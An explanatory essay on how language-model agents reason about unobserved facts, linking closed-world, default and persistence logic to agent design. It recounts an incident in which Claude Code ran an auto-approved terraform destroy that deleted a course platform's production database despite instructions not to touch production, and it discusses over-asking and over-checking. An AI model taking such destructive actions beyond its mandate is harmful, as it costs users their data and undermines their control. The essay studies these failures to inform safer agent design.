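# Closed-world assumptions in language-model agents' reasoning about what they have not observed

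## What an agent sees and what it has to assume

A language-model agent is a large language model connected to tools that let it run commands, edit files, query databases, and create or delete servers. Without tools, the model can only produce text. Programmers use agents to write and test software, and some also let them manage the machines the software runs on.

An agent sees only a small part of the system it acts on, but the effect of a command can depend on parts it has not seen. Deleting a folder is harmless if the folder is empty but very harmful if it holds the only copy of somebody's thesis. An agent that decides whether to delete the folder without first checking has to assume something about its contents. It may assume that anything not recorded does not exist, which logicians call a closed-world assumption. It may instead assume that the contents are typical, or that they have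 not changed since it last looked. Alternatively, it can leave the question open until it has looked or asked. When an assumption is right, as it often is, nobody notices that the agent made one.

### The agent loop

A program called the harness connects the model to the computer. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools, a few facts about the setting and the user's request. It sends this prompt to the model, which returns either a final reply or a request for a tool call, such as running `ls` to list a directory. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. This repeats until the model replies without requesting a tool call.

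Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* explains that the company's coding agent, Claude Code, runs on the same kind of loop. In a worked example from Anthropic, a user asks for a fix to the failing tests in `auth.ts`. The model first calls for a test run, and the output shows three failures. It then reads `auth.ts` and its test file. On its third turn it edits the code and reruns the tests, and all three pass. It ends with a short report to the user.

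In that example, the agent has seen only two of the project's files and two test runs. These don't show whether another program relied on the behaviour it has just changed, or whether a colleague is rewriting the same file on another machine. The harness supplies little of this information automatically. According to Bolin, the opening message about the local environment in Codex gives the working directory and the user's shell (the program that interprets typed commands). Other messages cover permissions, writable folders and any instructions the user has written down. For anything else, the model depends on what the user mentions and what its tool calls return.

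Some of what the tools return never reaches the model either. According to Anthropic, Claude Code by default reads back up to 30,000 characters of a command's output, and the model gets a preview and a file path when a result is too long to include. An agent that delegates a task to a second agent receives only the final result, not the steps. When a session nears the limit on how much text the model can take in at once, the harness replaces the older part with a summary, so the agent can lose information it has already seen, such as instructions from early in the conversation.

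Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, put this arrangement into mathematical form, as a partially observable Markov decision process. At each step t the environment has a state, sₜ. The environment state is everything true of the system, whether or not the agent has seen it. The agent takes an action aₜ, and the environment moves to a new state with probability P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ). The agent never receives the state itself. It receives an observation oₜ, which is what a tool call, file or message has actually shown it, and which depends on the state and the action through a second probability, O(oₜ | sₜ, aₜ). Its next action then depends on its history:

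hₜ = (o₀, a₀, r₀, …, aₜ₋₁, rₜ₋₁, oₜ)

The r terms are rewards, the numerical feedback that the environment returns. The agent's policy, π(aₜ | hₜ), assigns a probability to each possible action given that history.

The state does not appear in that last expression, so it can affect the agent's behaviour only through what the agent observes. Suppose an agent could be working on either a test copy of a database or the real one, and everything it has read so far would look the same in both cases. It will then choose a destructive command with the same probability in both.

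### The loss of the DataTalks.Club database

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, a community whose free courses in data engineering and machine learning have drawn more than 100,000 people. On the night of 26 February 2026, Claude Code deleted the live system behind those courses. Grigorev published a timeline early the next month in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* and added details in a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*.

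The story involves Terraform, a tool Grigorev knows well enough to teach. A Terraform user writes configuration files that list the servers, networks and databases a project should have, and Terraform creates, changes or deletes things until the cloud provider's systems match. To do this, it keeps a state file that maps each entry in the configuration to a real object, such as an entry named "foo" to the server with the identifier i-abcd1234, according to *Purpose of Terraform State* by HashiCorp, Terraform's maker. By default, the file is stored in the directory where Terraform runs. HashiCorp's *State* warns that users can lose a file kept there and recommends remote storage.

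Grigorev was moving a second website to AWS, Amazon's cloud service, where the course platform already ran. Claude Code advised him to keep the two projects separate. He had them share one private network instead, because that would save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He began the deployment at about 10 p.m. from a new computer, but the state file was still on the old one.

Terraform's plan listed about a hundred resources to create, where Grigorev expected five or six. He was running the agent without permission prompts, and it had started carrying out the plan before he took in the number. He stopped it and asked why there were so many. The agent explained that Terraform had no record of any existing resources.

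By then Terraform had created some duplicates. Grigorev told the agent to identify the new resources with AWS's command-line tool and to delete only those. In the interview, he recalls also telling it that this was production, that it must not touch anything old, and that it should show him the list first. While it worked, he fetched an archive of the Terraform folder from the old computer and pointed the agent to it so it could compare the new resources with the recorded ones. The agent unpacked the archive into the working folder. The old state file, which listed the whole course platform, replaced the new one, and Grigorev did not notice.

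The agent could not delete some of the duplicates. "I cannot do it. I will do a terraform destroy," it wrote, reasoning that Terraform had created these resources and that removing them the same way "would be cleaner and simpler". Grigorev thought this logical and let the command run. It took down the course site and deleted the database, the network, the load balancers and the rest of the platform, including two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. The nightly backups had disappeared too. Grigorev paid for a higher tier of AWS support, whose staff found a snapshot that he could not see from his own account. They restored the database from it 24 hours after the deletion, including a table with 1,943,200 rows.

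"This incident was my fault," Grigorev wrote. He had let the agent plan, apply and destroy, which removed the last point where a person would have read the list. He told Rootly that he does not think Claude is to blame, but he also says he would never have unpacked a production state file into that folder and then run destroy if he had been working by hand.

### Three kinds of assumption

Several wrong values had to coincide that night, and they came from different places. A program "assumes" a value when it acts as if the value were correct without an observation to support it, and the word implies no inner conviction.

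Terraform itself applied a closed-world assumption by treating anything missing from its record as nonexistent. Travellers read a railway timetable the same way. If it shows no train at three in the morning, they correctly conclude that there is none, because the railway lists all its trains. Terraform's record is complete in this way only when the right state file is in place. Terraform does check the real world before each plan, but by default, according to HashiCorp's description, this check covers the resources listed in the state file and does not search for others.

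A thread on HashiCorp's forum, *How to reinitiated local state when the infra is not changed?*, shows how misleading that check can be. The user d6u had lost the state file for two Google Cloud resources and asked Terraform only to refresh its record. Terraform reported that the infrastructure still matched the configuration, but an ordinary plan run on the same files proposed to create both resources. A reply explained that without the state data Terraform "must assume the resources need to be created". d6u discovered the mistake when the creation failed with an error that the resource already existed, whereas some of Grigorev's duplicates were created.

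Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, traces the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. The trouble began there, but the missing file does not explain the deletion. According to HashiCorp's *Destroy infrastructure*, `terraform destroy` removes only what the state file lists. While the fresh, nearly empty state file was in place, the agent was right that the command would remove the duplicates and spare production. That stopped being true once the old state file returned.

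The agent's error was therefore a persistence assumption. It assumed that what it had last seen, or what an action was meant to bring about, was still true. This assumption is usually safe, as when someone parks a car in the morning and walks back to the same spot in the evening. Anthropic says that Claude Code's harness now partly guards against the error by adding a note to the conversation when a file the model read earlier changes on disk. In Grigorev's case the agent had made the change itself. Its history presumably contained the command that unpacked the archive, so it already had some evidence of the change. It could also have checked again easily. HashiCorp's *terraform destroy command* explains that `terraform plan -destroy` lists what would be removed without removing anything. Even the destroy command normally prints its list and waits for someone to type "yes", but Grigorev's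 timeline refers to an auto-approve command, which skips the wait.

Grigorev had made an assumption of his own, that his Terraform state was in remote storage, where his other computer could reach it. This was a default assumption, meaning that he took an unseen value to be the typical one until something contradicted it. A driver who collects a rental car likewise expects the brake to be to the left of the accelerator and does not check. Remote state is about as ordinary to someone who teaches Terraform, and nothing contradicted Grigorev's assumption until the plan for a hundred resources appeared.

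Grigorev also expected the backups to outlive the database, which involved two kinds of assumption. He assumed that the snapshot AWS had made at two that morning still existed, and that backups generally survive the loss of what they back up. According to AWS's *Deleting a DB instance*, manual snapshots remain after a deletion, but automated backups in the same region are deleted with the database unless the user chooses to retain them. The page says that customers cannot recover those backups, but that the support team may be able to restore an accidentally deleted database for up to six days. Grigorev got his data back this way, though he hadn't known it was possible.

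He too made an assumption when he pointed the agent to the archive, which was that the cleanup had finished. He told Rootly that he "could have checked."

The kinds of assumption matter because each needs a different check. To correct a closed-world assumption, an agent has to search outside the record, in this case by querying AWS for what was running, since re-reading the state file would only have repeated the error. The agent can correct a default assumption by inspecting the particular case, for example by checking where this project's state was stored. It can correct a persistence assumption by looking again, just before acting, at something it has already seen.

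Each of those checks would have taken a minute or so, but which ones to make is much more obvious in hindsight than it was beforehand. The destroy command also depended on the agent's being logged in to the intended AWS account, on Terraform's working as its manual describes, on no other customer system sharing that network, and on endless other conditions. An agent that verified them all would never reach the command, and Grigorev, who has lost a database this way, still wants to use agents because doing the work by hand "would have taken me forever". Some mistakes are also harder to undo than others. Claude Code saves a copy of a file before editing it and can restore the old version, but Anthropic notes that it cannot do this for remote databases. So neither "always check" nor "assume the usual" works as a rule without limits on when an agent may act on what it has not seen.

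## Closed-world, open-world and default reasoning in logic

In the late 1970s, logicians and database researchers building programs that answered questions from stored facts needed exact rules for what a program could conclude when a fact was missing. These rules differ mainly in the conditions the stored facts must meet before a missing fact counts as evidence.

### The closed-world assumption

The formal definition comes from Raymond Reiter's *On Closed World Data Bases* (1977). It starts from a knowledge base, KB, which is a set of facts and rules. A ground atom is a single property or relation applied to named things, such as Owns(Ana, report.csv). KB entails an atom if the atom is true in every situation where everything in KB is true. The closed-world assumption adds to KB the negation (written ¬) of every ground atom that KB does not entail:

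CWA(KB) = KB ∪ {¬P : P is a ground atom and KB does not entail P}

Suppose a shared disk has two users, Ana and Ben, and three files, and that KB holds two facts:

Owns(Ana, report.csv)
Owns(Ben, backup.sql)

Two users and three files make six possible ownership atoms. KB entails two of them, so the closed-world assumption adds the negations of the other four: Ana does not own backup.sql, Ben does not own report.csv, and neither of them owns notes.txt. A cleanup program that deletes files without an owner would now delete notes.txt.

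An atom missing from the list can still follow from it by a rule. Suppose we add the rule that whoever owns a folder owns the files in it, and the facts that Ana owns a folder called drafts and that notes.txt is in drafts. KB now entails that Ana owns notes.txt, so the cleanup program leaves the file alone. The new information has removed an earlier conclusion. This never happens in classical logic, where a conclusion still follows when we add premises. Logicians call that property monotonicity, and they call closed-world reasoning non-monotonic because it lacks this property.

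The program needs two more assumptions to conclude that notes.txt has no owner at all, which Reiter (1981) lists separately in *Towards a Logical Reconstruction of Database Theory*. Domain closure means that the individuals in the database are the only ones that exist. Without this assumption, the four negations wouldn't cover a third user with an account. The unique name assumption means that different names stand for different things. Real computers often violate both assumptions. A background service can own files without appearing on any list of people, and a link can give one file two names, so a program that overwrites what looks like a spare copy may be overwriting the original.

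### "Ana or Ben"

The definition has a flaw. Suppose the login records show that either Ana or Ben owns notes.txt, but not which of them. Starting again from the two original facts, we add only this (∨ means "or"):

Owns(Ana, notes.txt) ∨ Owns(Ben, notes.txt)

Suppose a consistent knowledge base states that Ana or Ben owns notes.txt but does not entail that Ana owns it or that Ben owns it. The closed-world assumption then adds both ¬Owns(Ana, notes.txt) and ¬Owns(Ben, notes.txt), which together contradict the statement that one of them owns the file. The knowledge base is now inconsistent, and because every statement follows from a contradiction in classical logic, a program using it could derive that anybody owns anything.

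Reiter gives the same counterexample with letters for names, and then identifies a large class of knowledge bases in which the problem cannot arise. These consist of Horn clauses, which contain at most one atom that is not negated. In practice, Horn clauses are mostly plain facts and rules of the form "if A and B, then C". The folder rule is a Horn clause, but "Ana or Ben" is not. An ordinary table of facts meets the condition because it cannot express "one of these two".

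A consistent record can still be wrong about the world. The nearly empty state file in the DataTalks.Club incident contained no contradiction, but it omitted the whole course platform.

### Negation as failure, and who keeps the record

A program cannot usually write out everything its knowledge base fails to entail. Clark (1978), in *Negation as Failure*, describes a procedure that avoids this. The program tries to prove P, and if every possible proof fails, it infers not-P. The programming language Prolog handles negation in this way. Clark showed that the procedure yields only those negative facts that follow from a "completed" database, in which every "if" has become "if and only if". The textbook section *Complete Knowledge Assumption*, from *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, writes this out. If the only rules for a are a ← b₁, …, a ← bₙ, their completion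 is

a ⇔ b₁ ∨ … ∨ bₙ

so a is true only if one of the listed conditions is. An atom with no rules at all comes out false.

A coding agent reasons similarly when it searches a project for uses of a function, finds none and deletes the function. To meet the "every possible proof" condition, its search would have to cover every place where a use could appear, including other projects that import this one and programs that assemble the function's name while they run.

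The textbook also gives a house-wiring example, in which the user tells the program which switches are up and which circuit breakers are broken, and the program assumes all other switches are down and all other breakers work. This saves the user effort because most breakers work. But the inference depends on what the user has agreed to report. If the user had agreed to report only working breakers, a missing entry would mean that the breaker was broken.

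Reiter also argued for using closed worlds in databases because they save effort. He gives a table with four teachers, three students and four facts about who teaches whom, and asks who does not teach student B. Anyone reading the table would answer teachers c and d. Without the closed-world assumption, the logically correct answer is an empty list, because the table never states that c or d does not teach B. Adding the missing negative facts would fix this, but even this small example has eight of them, twice as many as the positive ones. An airline would have to list every pair of cities it does not connect.

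The closed-world assumption requires what Reiter calls "total knowledge about the domain being represented". Reiter explains in *On Reasoning by Default* that if nobody knew whether Air Canada flew directly from Vancouver to Chicago, leaving the flight out of the schedule would lead readers to conclude that there was no such flight.

Flight schedules and company databases are therefore safe to read as closed, like the railway timetable, because someone commits to keeping them complete. That commitment is limited in scope, so one airline's schedule is no evidence about another airline's flights. Nobody makes such a commitment for an agent's conversation history, so the history may not mention everyone who depends on a database.

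### The open-world assumption and certain answers

Under the open-world assumption, a yes-or-no question has three possible answers: yes if KB entails the statement, no if KB entails its negation, and unknown otherwise. With only the two original facts about the shared disk, the answer to "Does Ana own report.csv?" is yes. The answer to "Does Ana own notes.txt?" is unknown, and so is the answer to "Does Ana own backup.sql?", because nothing in KB rules out that she and Ben own it jointly. Imielinski (1999), in a review also titled *On Closed World Data Bases*, calls the open and closed readings of a database equally reasonable. The choice between them depends on how people maintain the record, which a reader cannot tell from the facts in it.

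(Machine-learning researchers sometimes use the same words differently. In *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025), a closed world is one where the regularities in past data continue to hold in the future.)

Open-world reasoning still allows some firm conclusions from incomplete information. Take the knowledge base with "Ana or Ben" in it. A completion is a full account of who owns what that agrees with everything in KB. Ana owns notes.txt in some completions, Ben does in others, and in some they both do. The certain answers to a query Q are the ones that hold in every completion:

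cert(Q, KB) = ⋂ {Q(D) : D is a completion of KB}

Q(D) is the set of answers to Q in completion D, and ⋂ keeps only the answers found in every completion. "Ana owns notes.txt" is not certain, but "somebody owns notes.txt" is. The cleanup program can therefore keep the file without finding out who owns it. Similarly, an agent that cannot tell which of two states a system is in can look for an action that would be right in both.

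The drawback appears when the program must establish that nobody owns a file before deleting it. Under the open-world assumption, a list of owners can never prove this, however long it is, because some completion always gives the file an owner who is not on the list. The program would need explicit negative facts or a guarantee that the list is complete.

### Default logic

People make many assumptions that neither rest on a complete record nor leave the question open. They expect a bird to fly, though they know about penguins. Reiter (1979), in *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, which appeared as a journal article the following year, proposes a logic for such cases. Its rules have three parts:

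prerequisite : justification / conclusion

If a reasoner believes the prerequisite, and the justification is consistent with everything it believes, it may adopt the conclusion. The rule for birds is Bird(x) : Flies(x) / Flies(x). A rule for a coding agent might be

OnLaptop(d) : Test(d) / Test(d)

meaning that a database d which the agent reaches at an address on the developer's laptop is a test copy, unless something contradicts that. Suppose the agent applies the rule and then reads a configuration file showing that the address forwards to the production server. "This is a test copy" is no longer consistent with what it believes, so the rule stops applying and the conclusion goes. The rule itself has not changed, and the address is still on the laptop. Reiter describes default conclusions as beliefs "which may well be modified or rejected by subsequent observations".

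The justification is a weak requirement, since it requires only that the agent have no evidence that the database isn't a test copy. An agent that has never opened the configuration file meets it more easily than one that has. A default rule therefore gives an agent no reason to look, and any reason must come from elsewhere, such as the consequences of being wrong.

Defaults can also conflict. The standard example is Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican. Quakers are typically pacifists and Republicans typically are not, so default logic produces two extensions, alternative sets of beliefs that a reasoner could reach by applying the rules. Nixon is a pacifist in one and not in the other. A cautious reasoner accepts only what every extension contains, much as with certain answers, and remains undecided about Nixon. A bolder reasoner picks one extension and accepts its conclusions.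 A database named "staging" that contains real customers' addresses raises the same difficulty, because the name suggests a test system and the addresses suggest a live one.

Withdrawing a default can mean withdrawing many conclusions that depend on it. Reiter imagines a travel-planning program that assumes its customer will start from Palo Alto and plans a whole trip on that basis. When it learns that the customer will start from Los Angeles, it has to redo the first leg and possibly the last, but not the middle. To find the affected parts, Reiter suggests storing each conclusion with the defaults that support it. This works for revising a plan, but if an agent has already dropped the tables in a database it took to be a test copy, withdrawing that belief won't restore them.

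McCarthy offered another formalism in *Circumscription* (1980). To circumscribe a property is to conjecture that the only things that have it are the ones that must have it, given the facts. His example is the puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a two-seat boat. A solver proposes walking half a mile upstream to a bridge, and points out that nobody said there wasn't one. Circumscription allows the conclusion that there is no bridge. It also handles "A or B" better than Reiter's definition does. Applied to notes.txt, it would give "either Ana is the only owner or Ben is", with no contradiction.

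In a puzzle, by convention, the only relevant objects are those mentioned, so McCarthy treated circumscription there as a rule of inference, but "in life it is a rule of conjecture". Someone beside a real river would treat the absence of a bridge as a hypothesis. Similarly, an agent can assume that a self-contained coding exercise mentions everything relevant, but on a company's live servers that assumption is closer to a conjecture.

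### The frame problem

An agent also has to know what remains true after it acts, which turned out to be surprisingly hard to express in logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates this with two rules: painting an object gives it the new colour, and moving an object gives it the new position. Suppose someone paints an object blue and then moves it into the garden. It follows in classical logic that the object is in the garden, but not that it is blue, because the rules leave open the possibility that moving an object changes its colour.

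The obvious solution is to write frame axioms, which state what each action leaves unchanged. With M actions and N properties, this takes almost M × N axioms, so a hundred commands and a thousand properties of a system would need nearly 100,000. Researchers instead looked for a way to express a general default, the common sense law of inertia, by which an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary. This default is the logical form of the persistence assumption. Reiter describes it as "in some sense a dual" of the closed-world assumption. Under the closed-world assumption, a reasoner infers a negative fact when it fails to prove the positive one, while under this default it infers a positive fact when it fails to prove the negative one.

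Inertia fails when an action has effects the reasoner did not consider. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a robot takes a teacup from a cupboard and updates its record of where the cup is. If a spoon was resting in the cup, the spoon has moved too. Many programs update only what the action directly concerned and leave everything else as it was, a strategy named after the advice to let sleeping dogs lie. The old state file inside Grigorev's archive was similarly overlooked, though it came with the archive as the spoon came with the cup.

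Logicians regard the technical problem as more or less solved. Philosophers took up the wider problem of how a robot could ever establish that it had revised every belief its action affected. Agents on shared computers face a further difficulty, because the law of inertia concerns the effects of actions that the reasoner knows about, and a colleague or a scheduled job may have changed the system without leaving any trace in the agent's history. To conclude that a file is still there, the agent must also make a closed-world assumption about events, namely that no other person or process has done anything to the file.

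### Three beliefs of an agent

An agent makes a closed-world assumption when it concludes that *the directory is empty* because it knows of no files there. The conclusion is sound if the agent has just listed the directory in full, because it then has local closed-world knowledge, meaning complete information about this one matter. But the plain `ls` command leaves out names that begin with a dot, so a directory containing only a `.env` file of passwords looks empty. The conclusion is much weaker if the agent never listed the directory and assumes it is empty because no file there has come up in the conversation.

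An agent's belief that *this is a test database* is normally a default assumption. The agent infers it from a sign, such as a name or an address, that usually indicates a test database. The same belief would be a closed-world conclusion, and a far safer one, if the company kept a complete register of production databases and the agent had searched it without finding this one.

The persistence assumption *the folder I created exists* has two parts, that the command worked and that nothing has removed the folder since. The law of inertia covers only the second part. The first is subject to what McCarthy calls the qualification problem, which is that nobody can list every condition that must hold for an action to succeed. In his example, a rowboat needs oars and rowlocks that are unbroken and fit each other, and one can always think of another requirement. An agent can often tell whether the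 command worked by reading its output.

The boundaries between closed-world, default and persistence assumptions are not sharp. Reiter treats all three as forms of one pattern, "In the absence of any information to the contrary, assume...", and the closed-world assumption can itself be written as a set of default rules with no prerequisite, : ¬P / ¬P for every atom P. The reliability of a closed-world conclusion depends on how complete the record is, that of a default on how common the typical case is, and that of a persistence assumption on how stable the system is.

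By this standard, much of what people call closed-world reasoning in agents is default reasoning. A closed-world reasoner always fills a gap with "no", whereas a default can fill it with "yes" or "no". An agent that assumes a configuration file exists at the usual path, without having seen it, is doing the opposite of closed-world reasoning and is just as much at risk of being wrong.

A language model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text from the text so far, without checking whether a knowledge base entails a statement. These logics describe the pattern of its conclusions, not how it reaches them. McCarthy defended this kind of description in 1980, arguing that ascribing beliefs to a program is often a useful way to analyse it, even when the program does not work by manipulating logical sentences.

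Experiments also suggest that most models follow no single rule. Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave 28 models problems based on 20 patterns of default reasoning, including the bird and Nixon examples. Several of the best models did well, but results varied widely between models and with the wording of the prompt. Most models either did not distinguish default conclusions from strict deductions or read "birds fly" as "all birds fly". Asking for step-by-step reasoning often lowered accuracy, by an average of 11% among models that had scored above 75% without it.

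*ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) directly tested how language models treat missing facts. Each of its 320 scenarios comes in three versions with identical facts. The prompt states that the record is incomplete, that it is complete, or that it is complete only for certain kinds of fact. In one scenario, a service may go live if it has passed its tests and has approval. The record shows that it passed the tests but does not mention approval. The right answer to whether the service may go live is "unknown" if the prompt states that the record is incomplete, and "false" if it states that the record is complete.

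The six models came from DeepSeek, Mistral and Meta. DeepSeek V4 Pro answered 94% of the questions correctly, but a program that ignored the stated rule and always treated missing facts the same way would have scored 70%. In the scenarios where the rule changes the answer, DeepSeek V4 Pro got all three versions right 77% of the time. Llama 4 Scout did so 18% of the time and Llama 4 Maverick 99%, so a language model can do the task.

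Closed-world errors were a minority of the errors. When the prompt stated that the record was complete for the relevant kind of fact, Mistral Medium 3.5 correctly answered "false" only 57% of the time, and it often answered "unknown". In a version where the models had to approve, deny or ask for more information, DeepSeek V4 Pro asked for more in 22% of the cases where the record already justified a denial. In 30% of the relevant cases where the evidence came from two sources, DeepSeek V4 Flash made the opposite error and treated a fact's absence from the incomplete source as proof that the fact was false.

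These results count against the idea that language models generally read "not mentioned" as "false", but they are weaker evidence about agents doing real tasks. Belardinelli and colleagues generated the questions from templates, and the models used no tools. The prompt also included instructions for treating missing facts and listed "unknown" as a permitted answer. An agent about to run a delete command usually has neither such instructions nor a list of answers that includes "unknown".

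## The case for assuming the usual

An agent that has to act on something it has not seen can assume the most likely value and continue. Developers who favor this approach accept that the assumption will sometimes be wrong. They argue that no agent can check everything, and that an agent should check only when a mistake would do more harm than the delay.

### The qualification problem

When McCarthy tried to write common-sense knowledge as sentences of logic, he ran into the qualification problem, which is that nobody can list every condition an action depends on. In his river-crossing puzzle, a solver proposes using a bridge, then a helicopter, then a winged horse. When someone shows him the intended solution, he objects that the boat might leak, and then that a sea monster might swallow it.

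A coding agent that runs a project's tests is in a similar position. The tests will do what the user wants only if the disk has space, the machine has the right version of each library, no test writes to a live database and nobody is halfway through changing the code. The agent could check all of these, but each check depends on further assumptions, so some will remain unchecked however long the agent continues. For example, listing a directory with `ls` gives accurate results only if `ls` is the standard program and not a user's replacement.

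McCarthy's solution was to write one general rule, that a boat can cross a river unless something prevents it, and apply circumscription to the obstacles. He works this through for a program that moves toy blocks. Three things can prevent it from putting block A on block C: one of them isn't a block, one of them has something on top of it, or A is too heavy. If the program finds none of the three, it concludes that nothing prevents the move. McCarthy acknowledges that this conclusion can be wrong if the list of obstacles is incomplete, but he thought that successful people and programs "must jump to such conclusions".

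Shaked and Weld faced the same difficulty in *Heuristics for Planning in Domains with Unbounded, Incomplete Information* (2003), with software agents that plan actions on a Unix file system or the internet. These systems are too large for a program to represent in full, so the closed-world assumption is invalid, they wrote, "yet the open-world assumption leads to paralysis". Their agent would look around while it planned rather than assume the usual, running commands such as `ls` and recording which directories it now knew completely. Their remark counts against an agent that refuses to act on anything unproved, but it doesn't settle how much an agent should look.

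The argument for defaults also depends on the usual value being right most of the time, and in software it often is. A language model trained on many projects can usually predict where configuration files are and what folders with common names contain. A folder called `node_modules`, for example, nearly always holds copies of published libraries that one command can download again, so an agent that deletes it to repair a broken installation will rarely do harm.

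Some defaults are also supported by a convention about what people should mention, which does not depend on frequency. In *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge*, McCarthy (1985) imagines a customer who orders a bird cage and receives one without a top. The customer can refuse to pay, even though he never said that his bird could fly. If the bird is a penguin, he should have mentioned it. This convention would give correct results even if most of the birds were penguins, though it would then waste effort. By the same convention, a user who asks an agent to clear out a folder called `build`, which normally holds only files that a program can regenerate, should say so if the folder also contains his thesis.

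The convention works only when the speaker knows about the exception. Grigorev could not have warned his agent that the Terraform state file was missing from the new computer, because he believed it was in remote storage. The convention also doesn't protect a colleague who keeps files in the same folder but took no part in the conversation.

### When a check is worth its cost

A short calculation makes the view precise. Let p be the probability that an assumption is wrong, L the loss from acting on it when it is wrong, and c the resources a perfect check uses, where a perfect check always reveals the truth in time to avoid the loss. L and c must be in the same unit, such as seconds of somebody's time.

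If the agent acts without checking, it loses L with probability p and nothing otherwise, so its expected loss is pL. If it checks first, it pays c in every case and avoids the loss. Checking therefore pays when

pL > c, or equivalently p > c/L

Suppose p is 0.02 and a check takes 10 seconds. If an agent is about to delete a directory that may hold eight hours (28,800 seconds) of somebody's work, the expected loss is 0.02 × 28,800 = 576 seconds, so it should check first. If the agent is about to create a scratch file, and someone would need a minute to fix a wrong location, the expected loss is 0.02 × 60 = 1.2 seconds, so it should go ahead without checking.

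| Action | Loss if wrong (L) | Expected loss (pL) | Cost of a check (c) | Checking pays if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the directory | 28,800 s | 576 s | 10 s | 0.035% (1 in 2,880) |
| Create the scratch file | 60 s | 1.2 s | 10 s | 16.7% (1 in 6) |

The last column shows how much doubt makes a check worthwhile. The agent would have to be more than 99.96% sure that nobody needed the directory's contents before deleting it without looking. It only has to be 84% sure of the scratch file's location to skip the check.

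An agent that follows this rule will make mistakes. If it creates fifty scratch files and each assumption has an independent 2% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. But checking all fifty would take 500 seconds and save 60 seconds on average, so a wrong assumption doesn't prove that the agent should have checked.

Most checks catch only a fraction d of the wrong assumptions, so a check is worth running when dpL > c. Under this rule, a 2% chance of losing eight hours also counts the same as a certain loss of 576 seconds, but someone who could lose the only copy of a thesis may reasonably set L much higher than the hours it took to write.

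### Approval fatigue

Claude Code originally asked its user for approval before running most commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a rate of 97%. Anthropic uses the term "approval fatigue" for when people see many such prompts and stop paying close attention to what they approve.

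Neither figure proves that users were careless, because most commands are harmless and an attentive person would approve them too. Better evidence comes from an experiment described in the same post, in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks. Once in each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful. Anthropic was also arguing for auto mode, which has a second model review the agent's actions and which blocked 89% of the same commands. Still, the drop in refusals over a session is consistent with fatigue.

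To apply the rule with these figures, suppose that one prompt in a thousand concerns a mistake that would waste eight hours. A user who caught every such mistake would save an average of 28.8 seconds per prompt. A user who catches 13.6% of them saves 3.9 seconds, so a prompt that delays this user for longer than that loses time overall. Each prompt also makes the user a little less likely to notice a dangerous one later, and c should include this effect too.

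Users who tire of permission prompts can turn them off. Grigorev had done so on the night he lost his database, and a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. If an agent asks about everything, its user may therefore stop reviewing its actions altogether. Users do object when a question gives them something to judge, and they reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval.

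Other developers complain about interruptions. OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide* says the makers of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, found that the model sometimes stopped to ask what to do next, which caused "unnecessary friction" in longer tasks. They told the model to be proactive because users could reject any edit. For developers who want the model to act more autonomously, the guide offers a sample prompt that forbids asking the user to confirm assumptions, because "you can always adjust later". Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, lists asking more clarifying questions than a simple task needs as a form of overcaution.

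"You can always adjust later" assumes that L is small, which is true of an edit the user can reject but not of a deleted database. The companies also make this distinction. The OpenAI guide adds that an agent should turn to the user at a much lower level of uncertainty when using a tool that deletes files than when using a search tool. A later guide, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, recommends "reasonable, reversible assumptions" and tells the model to stop before irreversible or destructive actions. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

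Most of this evidence concerns asking people, but an agent can often find out by looking. Listing a directory takes a second or two and interrupts nobody, so approval fatigue is a poor reason to delete a directory without listing it first. Agents can also search too much. Cursor's developers found that a prompt demanding thoroughness made GPT-5 search repeatedly on small tasks when its existing knowledge was enough.

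### Estimating p and L

McCarthy doubted that probabilities could replace defaults. He argued in 1980 that people settle on the normal reading of a situation, such as a puzzle about crossing a river by boat, before they consider bridges or sea monsters, "let alone their probabilities". An agent that has never thought of a possibility cannot include it in a probability estimate.

One answer is to estimate p from experience. An agent, or the company that trains it, could count how often folders with a certain kind of name held something people needed. Counting these cases doesn't require anyone to imagine their causes beforehand. But the count may come from the wrong population. McCarthy later observed that the general probability that a bird can fly may be irrelevant to whether a particular bird can. Similarly, a rate taken from public code projects may not fit one company's servers.

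It also takes many cases to show that a probability is small. If an assumption has held in all of n independent cases, we can be 95% confident only that p is below roughly 3/n. Showing that p is under 1 in 2,880, the level at which the agent could delete the directory without looking at it, would take about 8,600 cases with no failures.

The agent needs an accurate p mainly when pL is close to c. When L is very large, almost any believable p justifies a ten-second look. For the scratch file, the estimate of p could be several times too low without changing the decision.

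Errors in L are more dangerous. L is the loss if the assumption is false, so the agent has to estimate it for a situation it considers unlikely. Suppose an agent assumes a database is a test copy and estimates the loss from deleting it. If it bases the estimate on that assumption, the loss is a few minutes and checking seems pointless. The correct L is the loss from deleting the production database. Anthropic's examples of the "honest mistakes" that auto mode is meant to catch include an agent that misjudges how far the damage would spread because it mistakes a shared resource for a test one. An agent can make the same error when it calls an action reversible, since the action may be reversible only if a backup exists, and the agent may not have checked for one.

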